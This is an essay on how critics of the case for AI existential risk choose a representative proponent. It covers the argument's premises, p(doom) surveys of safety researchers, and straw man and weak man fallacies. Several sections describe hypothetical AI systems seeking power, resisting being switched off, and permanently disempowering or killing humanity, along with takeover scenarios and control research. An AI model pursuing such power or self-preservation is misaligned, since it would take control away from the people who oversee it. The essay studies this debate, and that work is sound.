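# Choosing a representative proponent when criticising the case for AI existential risk

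## The argument, the people who make it, and why critics must choose

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A proponent is someone who argues that this risk is serious, whatever probability they give it. A critic is someone who argues against a proponent's claim. The two groups overlap, because many people who think the risk deserves money and research also say publicly that the best-known proponents have the argument wrong.

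Proponents share no creed or founding text, so a critic must choose a person, a document or a reconstruction as the representative proponent. Other proponents can then reply that they never held the view being criticised, and often they will be right.

### Five premises

Strip away the scenarios and the case for AI existential risk usually comes down to something like this:

1. People will build AI systems that outperform humans at the kinds of work that bring power, such as science, business and military strategy.
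2. Such a system may pursue aims of its own.
3. Those aims may conflict with ours.
4. We may fail to notice the conflict, or to correct it, in time.
5. The result may be irreversible.

For premise 2, a system has "aims" if it keeps steering towards an outcome, whether or not it has an inner life. *The Problem*, an introductory essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which keeps steering towards a won game whatever its opponent does.

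Premise 3 concerns misalignment, in which an AI system's aims differ from those its makers intended. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that some writers apply the word to a system's goals and others to its behaviour. The degree of misalignment matters more than the definition. In Thorstad's example, a system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but this would not be worrying. The argument for catastrophe requires much stronger misalignment, such as a system that values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disempowerment of everyone alive.

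An AI with odd aims also wouldn't necessarily come into conflict with humans over them. Proponents usually argue that it would by appealing to instrumental convergence, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. Some intermediate goals, like acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, help with almost any final goal, so very different agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad thinks proponents conclude too much from this. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The claim that an AI would pursue power, to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, is much stronger than the claim that power would be useful to it. MIRI would answer that Thorstad has scruples, but that developers don't know how to give an artificial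 mind lasting ones, because training shapes how a system behaves without guaranteeing what it will pursue once it is powerful. Much of the technical dispute is about whether that reply is right.

The five premises are a simplification, but not an arbitrary one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how public speakers reason about AI risk, recorded roughly this chain of reasoning 14 times among 12 speakers. It also recorded a rival chain six times among four speakers. The rival chain rests on the intelligence gap alone (a far cleverer entity could outmanoeuvre us, so we couldn't control it) and includes much less about what the AI would want.

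### From "may" to "will almost certainly"

Four of the five premises contain the word "may". Changing it changes the argument, even if every noun stays where it was.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours hedges each step of the argument. In *Loss of control*, it writes that humans "will likely" build advanced AI with long-term goals, that such systems "may be inclined to seek power", that they "could" succeed in disempowering humanity, and that people "might" create them anyway. On that basis, it places the problem in its highest priority category. This version only needs each step to be a realistic possibility, because the stakes are so high. A critic has to show that at least one step is really improbable, or that the steps are improbable enough in combination.

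MIRI states the case more strongly. It says artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, is "very likely" to show goal-oriented behaviour and "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares made the same case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the book's thesis: if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

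The near-certainty view is that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Critics sometimes leave out the conditions in this claim. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that everyone will certainly die. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building such AI, and they think it would save us.

Claims with stronger verbs also need more support. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, identifies three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length in their book and two more that they barely defend. The reviewer agrees with about half of the book. One of the two barely defended premises is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that. If this is false, premise 2 of the cautious version can still hold, since some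 developers might build a superintelligence with other long-term goals anyway. The near-certainty view would be much harder to defend, because a safe kind of superintelligence would be a counterexample.

The clearest example of two different arguments sharing one structure is a disagreement over probabilities between Carlsmith and Soares. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the case into six premises, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied them: 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 5% by 2070. An appendix condenses the six premises into three. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used the three-premise version with his own probabilities.

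| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 85% |
| Systems that won't seek power against our wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| The deployed power-seeking systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
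| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Carlsmith and Soares barely differ on the first row. They differ most on the third, which is whether misaligned systems, once out in the world, would win. Carlsmith expects warning shots and some competent human reaction to them. Soares expects an AI that could, for instance, design lethal nanomachines, so any reaction would come too late. A critic who persuaded Soares to go from 95% to 20% on that row, and from 95% to 35% on the row above, would have changed his view a great deal, but only to roughly that of Carlsmith, who describes his own conclusion as "disturbingly substantive".

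Carlsmith's exact probabilities don't deserve much weight. When he tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to over 10%. Soares also distrusts the method. He thinks people who multiply long chains of estimates tend to get results that are too low, because they don't fully imagine how different the world would be if the earlier steps had already come true. Carlsmith acknowledges this concern, but replies that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

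Carlsmith is a moderate proponent, someone who thinks the risk is serious but rejects the view that catastrophe is nearly certain. "Moderate" refers only to the probability a proponent assigns to catastrophe, so a moderate proponent may still be angry or want drastic laws.

### Who is who

Yudkowsky has been making the case for about two decades, and Soares is his colleague and co-author. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, writes and edits much of the institute's public material. In August 2025 he posted *The Problem* to LessWrong, the forum where a lot of this debate takes place.

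Bostrom supplied much of the argument's vocabulary. For years, his book *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first one an educated reader would pick up on the subject, and critics who learned the subject from it sometimes still direct their criticism at it.

William MacAskill and Buck Shlegeris come up repeatedly as moderate proponents. MacAskill is a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement and 80,000 Hours. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. That research makes sense only if misalignment is a real danger that people might survive.

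Among the critics, Matthew Barnett and two colleagues at Mechanize, a company he co-founded that aims to automate work with AI, have written one of the sharpest attacks on Yudkowsky and Soares. Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, goes through the academic versions of the argument premise by premise.

### What a p(doom) measures

People in this debate often state their p(doom), the probability they assign to an existential catastrophe from AI. The number is useful for telling someone at 0.1% from someone at 90%, but finer comparisons are risky because people define the event and the time span differently.

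People differ over which event they mean. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes people who talk about p(doom) to mean the chance that humans go extinct soon, say within a hundred years. Philosophers tend to use broader definitions. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses four broad approaches to defining existential catastrophe, and human extinction is only one of them. Carlsmith counts anything that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, so a world in which humans live on permanently under AI rule would probably qualify. But he leaves out disasters in which AI hands power to the wrong humans, which another person might well include.

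A commenter on King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gives an example of how p(doom) figures can mislead. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that AI will probably take control away from humanity. Bob says his is 5%. He thinks a loss of control is 95% likely, but he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone and thinks the loss would be worth accepting. Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. They couldn't tell from the two numbers that they nearly agree about what will happen and disagree mainly about whether it is acceptable.

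Comparing probabilities that assume different conditions is just as misleading. King lists several probabilities that all go by the same name, including the chance that AI kills us within ten years and the chance that we die soon after somebody builds a superintelligence. Carlsmith's table shows how much the condition matters. His 5% includes a 35% chance that nobody can build the relevant systems by 2070. If we assume that somebody can, his other estimates give 7%. The same assumption raises Soares's figure from 77% to 90%, again with his other estimates unchanged.

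So comparing the published figures isn't a safe way to tell who is more worried. MIRI's 90% is for extinction, assuming governments don't act. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose, as Kraus recounts, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, which is a forecast about one person rather than humanity. Even a single person's numbers can be hard to reconcile. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has said that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%. He may have become more pessimistic, or he may have been answering two different questions.

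### Picking an opponent

Critics know they must choose which version of the argument to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to". They settle on Yudkowsky as the community's central figure, and on his book with Soares as the nearest thing to a canonical case. Thorstad, writing seven months later, built his paper around Carlsmith's six premises instead, and said that the formulations he had chosen would be "representative of many, though perhaps not all". Both papers criticise the case for AI existential risk, but the people they answer were some 70 percentage points apart on Carlsmith's premises.

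Proponents have been complaining about such choices for years. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, had a category called "Skeptics of Strawman" for people who had met only the weaker arguments, or who had found a hole in one route to disaster and taken it for a hole in all of them. (A straw man, strictly, is a distortion of what an opponent holds, which is a different fault from answering a weak argument that somebody really made.)

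Imagine three people leaving a public lecture. Ruth, the speaker, spent an hour arguing that nobody could know that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Sam, who works on AI safety and puts the risk at one in ten, tells her she wasted the evening because nobody serious believes it would. Their friend Ines mentions a bestselling book that makes this claim in its title.

Ines is right, and Sam should withdraw the remark. The near-certainty view has real and prominent defenders, and Ruth did not invent it. Still, nothing in her lecture touched one in ten, and if she goes home thinking that she has dealt with AI existential risk, Sam has a fair complaint that he put badly. Much depends on what he meant by "serious". He could have been thinking of the people with the best arguments, or of the ones whom politicians listen to, or just of the people he works with. Each reading suggests a different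 rule for choosing a representative proponent:

- **Strongest:** answer the version of the case that is hardest to refute, however few people hold it.
- **Most influential:** answer the version that does most to shape what the public and governments believe and do.
- **Most typical:** answer the version that the largest share of proponents would recognise as their own.

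## How widely concerned researchers differ

To follow any of these rules, a critic needs to know roughly what proponents believe. Proponents disagree about at least four things: how probable a catastrophe is, what would cause it, how suddenly the dangerous stage would come, and what to do about it. Two proponents who agree on one of these can still disagree on another.

### How probable

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two camps in AI safety. Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers in the field. He recalls asking MIRI, when he was making AI grants, why he should fund it over its better-connected rivals, and being told "moral clarity". Most people in AI safety, he writes, are uncertain and confused. They see a chance of "5 or 15 or 30 percent" that AI turns against humanity catastrophically, and they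 also worry about milder outcomes, such as humanity fading into the background the way kings and nobles did. He guesses that MIRI's figure is around 95–99%, though he finds the institute cagey about it.

Alexander, who calls himself "a boring moderate" and has a p(doom) below 25%, belongs to the larger camp and doesn't claim to have counted anyone. But published individual estimates do cover the range he describes. Yampolskiy gave 99% in 2024, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5% is near the bottom for someone who still calls the risk disturbing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk at about 10–25%, based on their interviews.

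The best recent evidence on how these views are distributed comes from a February 2026 poll of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people said 70% or more.

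Some of these people fall between Alexander's two camps. About a quarter put the risk at 50% or higher, and someone at 60% fits neither of his descriptions very well.

It is less clear whom the 59 represent. One commenter on the results guessed that the circle the organisers invited from accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another listed five groups outside that circle: MIRI, the campaigners of Pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how AI systems interact with one another and with society, and Anthropic's staff. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented. If MIRI was not one of them, the poll understates how many proponents hold the near-certainty view.

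The question also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, which some respondents wanted to keep separate. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, and added that a disempowered humanity might still have a good future. Shlegeris, commenting under the results, gave about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of literal extinction at around 25%. Multiplying the 35% by the 25% gives Shlegeris roughly a 9% chance of extinction through a takeover in the next decade. A critic could fairly cite either the 35% or the 9%, but the first would make him look like a pessimist and the second would make him look fairly relaxed.

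Earlier polls of safety researchers show how much the answer depends on who is asked, and how. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett approached 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) gives their median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe as about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. In May 2021, Bensinger put two questions to about 117 people, many of them at the same organisations, and 44 replied (*Existential risk from AI survey results*, 2021). He first asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted, and the median answer was 30%.

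Bensinger's 30% median is odd, because Carlier, Clarke and Schuett counted deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so their figure should have been higher. MIRI's staff explain some of the gap. They made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the other, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%. But if we drop them, along with everyone who named no employer, the median only falls to 26%. The form of the question probably mattered too. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, while Bensinger let people write any number. He also suspected that some respondents knew his own high estimate and moved their answers towards it.

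Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% in answer to something close to his first question. Among those who answered, 11 of 19 (58%) did. If someone who had spent years talking to people in his own field could be that far off, outsiders should be careful about saying what "AI safety people" think.

The figures of 10% in 2020, 20% or 30% in 2021 and 25% in 2026 don't show a trend, because different people were answering different questions.

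### Safety researchers and other AI researchers

All three polls went to people who were already worried. Field wanted to know why AI experts in general disagree, and emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after reading one of four short articles. They also said how well they knew various technical terms. Respondents were not asked for a probability in any of the nine statements.

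The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that we can always switch a misbehaving AI off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge by themselves, and to want technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. The first cluster wanted AGI sooner. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Field defined for respondents as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

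| Statement | All: share agreeing | Safety researchers: mean | Academics: mean | Industry: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
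| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

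Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation is weak (−0.23), and scepticism could instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find a subject silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The reading didn't clearly change anyone's mind, which also counts a little against Field's explanation.

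The two clusters are too coarse to tell proponents apart. Yudkowsky and Carlsmith would presumably both be in the cluster of people who see AI as an uncontrollable agent, although Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe is many times Carlsmith's.

A critic would most like to use the column for safety researchers, but it seems to rest on only about seven people. Safety researchers were 9.3% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported Field's study. Every mean in their column is a multiple of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example, and 4.71 is 33/7), which suggests about seven answers. With seven people, one person switching from 1 to 5 would move a mean by 0.57. That is more than the gap between safety researchers and academics on whether AIs will lack goals, or on whether they will develop a drive to preserve themselves.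 The gaps on the off switch and on whether the risks are overstated are probably real, because they are about three times as large and safety researchers would be expected to differ from their colleagues on those questions.

Larger surveys have since appeared, but their headline figures pool all kinds of AI expert. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,260 AI researchers who answered in the summer of 2024. Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. The result shows that proponents have unusual priorities, but not how many researchers think the risk is real, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud. *Views on AI Existential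 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 5% was the median estimate in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, with a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered that version of the question. O'Donovan and colleagues dislike such questions because they think they treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain they are. That complaint is fair, but a question that allows only one worry also leaves out how seriously researchers take the others.

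Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, these experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so we can learn very little about extinction from the figure, although it sounds more alarming than anything the safety leaders said in February.

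### By what route

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked their respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible:

- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Many AIs have learned in training to seek influence. They behave well until some shock makes it worth their while to stop.
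- AIs pursue things that are easy to measure in place of what people care about. Alexander's example is a robot policeman, told to reduce the crime rate, who makes it as hard as possible to report a crime.
- AI leads to a war between human states.
- People misuse AI deliberately.

The median answers for these five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Many respondents had firm views despite these low medians, and at least one gave 70% or more to each scenario. A critic who proves that no single AI could suddenly take over the world seriously weakens the position of someone who gave the first scenario 70%, but hardly affects that of someone who gave war 70%.

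More recently, some of the attention has moved to people who use AI to seize power. At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more effort into this danger, which includes the creation of a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards putting less effort into takeover by misaligned AI. That doesn't mean they thought misalignment was the smaller threat, since people often recommend extra effort for whatever others have neglected, and one commenter found the question confusing. The shift matters for critics because an AI that helps a dictator can be doing exactly what its owner wants, so the case for this danger doesn't need the premises about AI systems with aims of their own. Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence could all succeed without refuting it.

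### How sudden

Alexander's two camps also expect different amounts of warning. The larger camp hopes to get close enough to the frightening systems to understand the threat, win more public support, and then decide what to do. MIRI doesn't expect a clear enough "warning shot" for this plan to work. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed on the same point in 2021, and it accounted for much of the difference between their probability estimates.

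Views within the field on how suddenly AI will advance have also shifted. In the 2020 poll, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario, with its rapid jump in capability, since their first year in the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett warned against reading too much into this, because some people may have found the jump as plausible as ever but come to think that something else would go wrong first.

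An early date for AGI and a sudden transition are separate predictions, though people often conflate them. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks several milestones separately. One is the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later one is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. The time between the two is a rough measure of how sudden the transition would be. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter expected the automated coder somewhat earlier than Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, did, and the AI that outperforms experts somewhat later. He therefore expected the transition to start sooner and take longer than Lifland did, which his date for AGI alone would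 not have shown.

### What to do

The two camps in Alexander's review want conflicting policies. MIRI proposes to ban all research that makes AI more capable, starting now, and to resume it in some distant future when the prospects look better. The larger camp wants to keep AI companies honest, study how AI systems come to have goals, and help the more responsible companies, such as Anthropic, stay in the race, whereas MIRI's ban would stop those companies too. Alexander reports that MIRI finds this moderate programme pathetic, like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

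Proponents who give the same probability of catastrophe can disagree about policy. Of two who both put it at 20%, one might organise a protest against a company while the other trains its next model. Support for restricting AI is also not limited to people who think catastrophe is nearly certain. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that roughly two-thirds of alignment researchers (people who work on giving AI systems the aims their makers intend) seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, and if the other polls are any guide, most of them did not hold the near-certainty view. Altman, Amodei and Musk have named probabilities similar to those of the safety leaders, yet all three run companies that build the technology.

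Concerned researchers also disagree about funding priorities. When asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, the summit's respondents favoured advocacy and policy work. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI, in order to mark it "much more".

### Forecasts that move

Any description of what proponents think needs a date, because their forecasts can change within months. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount, three months after the project had published the model behind both. In its next update, the project brought its dates forward slightly again and was somewhat more confident in them. The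 shift extended beyond people who work on AI risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of experts and skilled forecasters polled in April and May had, over the previous nine months, raised its expectations of AI's impact.

Dates like Kokotajlo's are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and people who agree on them can still differ widely on how dangerous it will be. Among the safety leaders polled in February, those who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in their dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

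The two are still connected, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts in May and June how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answer was 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. An expert who gave those two answers and then became convinced that progress would be rapid should move most of the way to 10%. That would be a large increase, but the expert's estimate would still be far below Yudkowsky's.

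## Straw man, weak man and other ways to misstate a side

Proponents disagree so much that almost any claim about what "AI safety people believe" is false of at least one of them, but such a claim is not always a fallacy. A critic can misstate a side by distorting what a member said, quoting a member accurately but treating the quotation as the whole case, inventing an opponent, or blaming one person for another's opinion. People call all of these straw men, but it is useful to distinguish them because each needs a different correction.

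### Distorting what somebody said

For the straw man proper, Walton (1996), in *The straw man fallacy*, starts from a definition in Johnson and Blair's logic textbook. An arguer M commits the fallacy against an arguer N when three conditions hold:

1. M attributes a position, Q, to N.
2. N's position is not Q but a different one, R.
3. M criticises Q as though N actually held it.

If a critic never attributes a position to anyone, he is only criticising an idea. If his opponent holds the position, the critic has described him correctly, however silly the position is. If the critic misstates the opponent's position but doesn't use the mistake against him, he has only misquoted him. Walton says students tend to miss this last point and call every misquotation a straw man.

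In Walton's example, Bob, a moderate green, is arguing with Arlene about pollution laws. She tells him that people like him want to make the planet as pristine as it was hundreds of years ago, and that he is therefore committed to abolishing private property and industry. Some greens may hold views close to that, but Bob doesn't. Arlene has attributed to him a position from the radical end of his movement.

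On this definition, it makes no difference whether anybody else holds Q. In *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander instead describes a straw man as "a terrible argument nobody really holds". On his definition, a critic can answer the charge by finding one person who holds the argument, whereas on Johnson and Blair's it has to be the person the critic was answering. Ruth and Sam's quarrel after the lecture partly depends on which definition is used. Ruth can answer the charge on Alexander's definition by citing the bestselling book that Ines mentioned, but on Johnson and Blair's the book would not have helped her if she had spent the hour attributing the near-certainty view to Sam.

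An easy way to turn R into Q is to leave out a qualification. Walton connects this with the much older fallacy of *secundum quid*, treating a qualified claim as an absolute one. Critics do this when they drop the "if anyone builds it" from Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis.

It can be hard to establish what R is. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, imagines a job candidate who says he has written "a number of books" on a topic. A member of the hiring committee can find only one. The candidate protests that he was also counting the ones he co-wrote, one about to come out, and one he hasn't yet submitted. Lewiński doubts that the candidate had any exact meaning of "book" in mind for the committee to distort. The two are arguing over what the word should mean, and each prefers the meaning that suits them.

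The phrase "losing control to AI" is vague. A proponent who warns about it may never have decided whether it includes a world in which people hand most decisions to machines and are happy with the result. A critic who assumes that it does ought to say so, though she hasn't necessarily distorted the proponent's view. Under Walton's sensible rule for such cases, an opponent who is present can say what he means now, although he is still bound by what he said earlier. If he is absent, the critic should stay close to his words and give him the benefit of the doubt when they are ambiguous.

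### Quoting the wrong person accurately

A critic can follow Walton's rule and still mislead people about a side. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, Talisse and Aikin (2006) distinguished misrepresenting an opponent's view from selecting a weak one. The selective form is now usually called the weak man. Aikin and Casey set it out in 2011 and broke it into three steps in *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014). The critic picks the weakest of an opponent's actual arguments, defeats it, and then draws or implies a larger conclusion about the opponent's case or competence.

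In their example, Serenity argues that local, seasonal farming needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, avoids long-distance transport and supports local economies. Archer answers that the fuel saved on transport is trivial, and declares the whole local food movement "loco". He may well be right about the fuel, but he doesn't address Serenity's other reasons.

The weak part can also be a person or group. Alexander's example is an atheist who argues against religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, which is notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals. In August 2006, a commenter on the journalist Kevin Drum's blog coined the term "nut-picking" for the online version of this habit, in which someone searches comment sections for the silliest person on the other side and presents them as typical.

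A high p(doom) does not by itself make someone a weak man. Someone who puts the probability at 99% has a harder claim to defend than someone at 20%, but may have thought about it longer and argue for it better. A proponent who complains that a critic has chosen a weak man should be able to say what is weak about that person's argument.

An accurate quotation can still misrepresent a side. Suppose your manager asks what the applicants for a job are like, and you say only that one of them misspelled the company's name. Even though that's true, your manager will conclude that the applicants are weak, because you would presumably have mentioned a good one. Philosophers call this kind of suggestion an implicature. It arises because we assume that people who answer a question are trying to be relevant and informative.

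A critic with only an hour or 800 words to discuss AI existential risk can't answer every proponent, and the audience assumes she has chosen an argument worth answering. If she answers only one, they will take it to be about the best the other side has. Quoting it accurately doesn't correct that impression, because the quotation shows only that somebody made the argument, not how it compares with the ones she left out.

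The critic can remove the suggestion by saying what she is leaving out. She could do this in a few seconds by saying, "I am answering the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, and people who think it merely possible need a different reply." If Ruth had said this at the start of her lecture, Sam would have had very little to complain about.

### Inventing an opponent, or borrowing one

A hollow man differs from a weak man in that nobody made the argument being criticised. As Aikin and Casey describe it, the critic makes up a silly position, attributes it to a real but vaguely defined opponent, and knocks it down to suggest that the other side isn't worth talking to. A common sign is a phrase like "some say", which makes the claim almost impossible to check. Their example is a 2012 column in which Peggy Noonan of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote a speech on behalf of "some left-wing men",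 who offer to tolerate the killing of children up to the age of 15 and expect to be allowed to insult women in return. She named no one who had said anything like this.

A critic can be vague about opponents who exist, so vagueness alone doesn't prove a hollow man. American presidents, for example, traditionally don't name their opponents in the State of the Union address. A critic who writes that "some people think AI will certainly kill us" is describing a real view vaguely, and can fix the sentence by naming someone who holds it.

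The collateral straw man, in which a critic answers one opponent as if they had made another opponent's claim, is probably the easiest mistake to make in arguments about AI. Most theories of fallacy assume a dispute between two people, but this mistake requires at least three. Lewiński examines such disputes in *Polylogical fallacies* (2013) and *Argumentative Polylogues* (2014).

Lewiński invents an exchange among three real candidates in Egypt's 2012 presidential election. Ahmed Shafiq, an official of the fallen Mubarak regime, wants Mubarak's people to stay in power. Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood wants to remove them and bring in a new Islamic order, which he says Egyptians want. Hamdeen Sabahy opposes both the old regime and Islamist rule. When Sabahy says that removing Mubarak's people need not lead to an Islamic republic, Shafiq accuses him of inconsistency, claiming that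 Sabahy had just said Egyptians crave an Islamic order. Sabahy has to point out that it was Morsi who said that.

This case meets all three of Johnson and Blair's conditions, so it is a kind of straw man. It differs from other kinds because Shafiq didn't get Q by exaggerating Sabahy's words or making any up. He faithfully reported a central claim of one opponent and attributed it to the other, who was on the same side of the revolution. A critic of AI existential risk who does this may feel safe because she has a quotation and a page number for every word, but she is still attacking a straw man if she is answering Shlegeris and the quotations are from Yudkowsky.

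A critic can combine two people's views into a position that neither would accept. Walton found a description of this in the logician Augustus De Morgan's *Formal Logic* of 1847. The critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another premise from others, then attributes the conclusion to the whole party. Suppose one proponent expects superhuman AI in three years and thinks three years of research would be enough to make it safe. Another thinks the research will take 30 years but doesn't expect superhuman AI for 40. A critic could report that these people expect AI in three years and need 30 to prepare for it, so by their own account there is no point in trying. Each number comes from one of the proponents, but both of them think there is enough time.

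Lewiński's other fallacy, the false dilemma, misstates the range of positions. Shafiq and Morsi both talked as if Egypt had to choose between the two, which left no room for Sabahy. A debate about AI can likewise leave out the positions between its two sides when one person thinks disaster is nearly certain and the other thinks AI is a harmless tool. Proponents do this as well as critics. Anyone who says you must either support a worldwide ban or admit you don't take the risk seriously has left out most of the safety leaders polled in February.

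### When a weak target is fair game

Critics are allowed to answer bad arguments. In Aikin and Casey's example, Brad says he has heard quite a few arguments against gay marriage. Angelina offers a particularly bad one, from a blogger who said that if gay marriage were allowed, nothing would stop him marrying his box turtle. It is probably the weakest argument available, but Angelina hasn't suggested that the others are like it, and Brad has already said that there are others. Aikin and Casey add that a weak argument may have many adherents and take up much of a debate, so somebody has to refute it.

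Aikin and Casey think that selection becomes fallacious when the critic uses it to close an argument before it has had a proper hearing and to make the opponents look too incompetent to deserve one. They join the two misuses with an "and", but either seems bad enough by itself, since even a polite critic can announce far too early that the question is settled.

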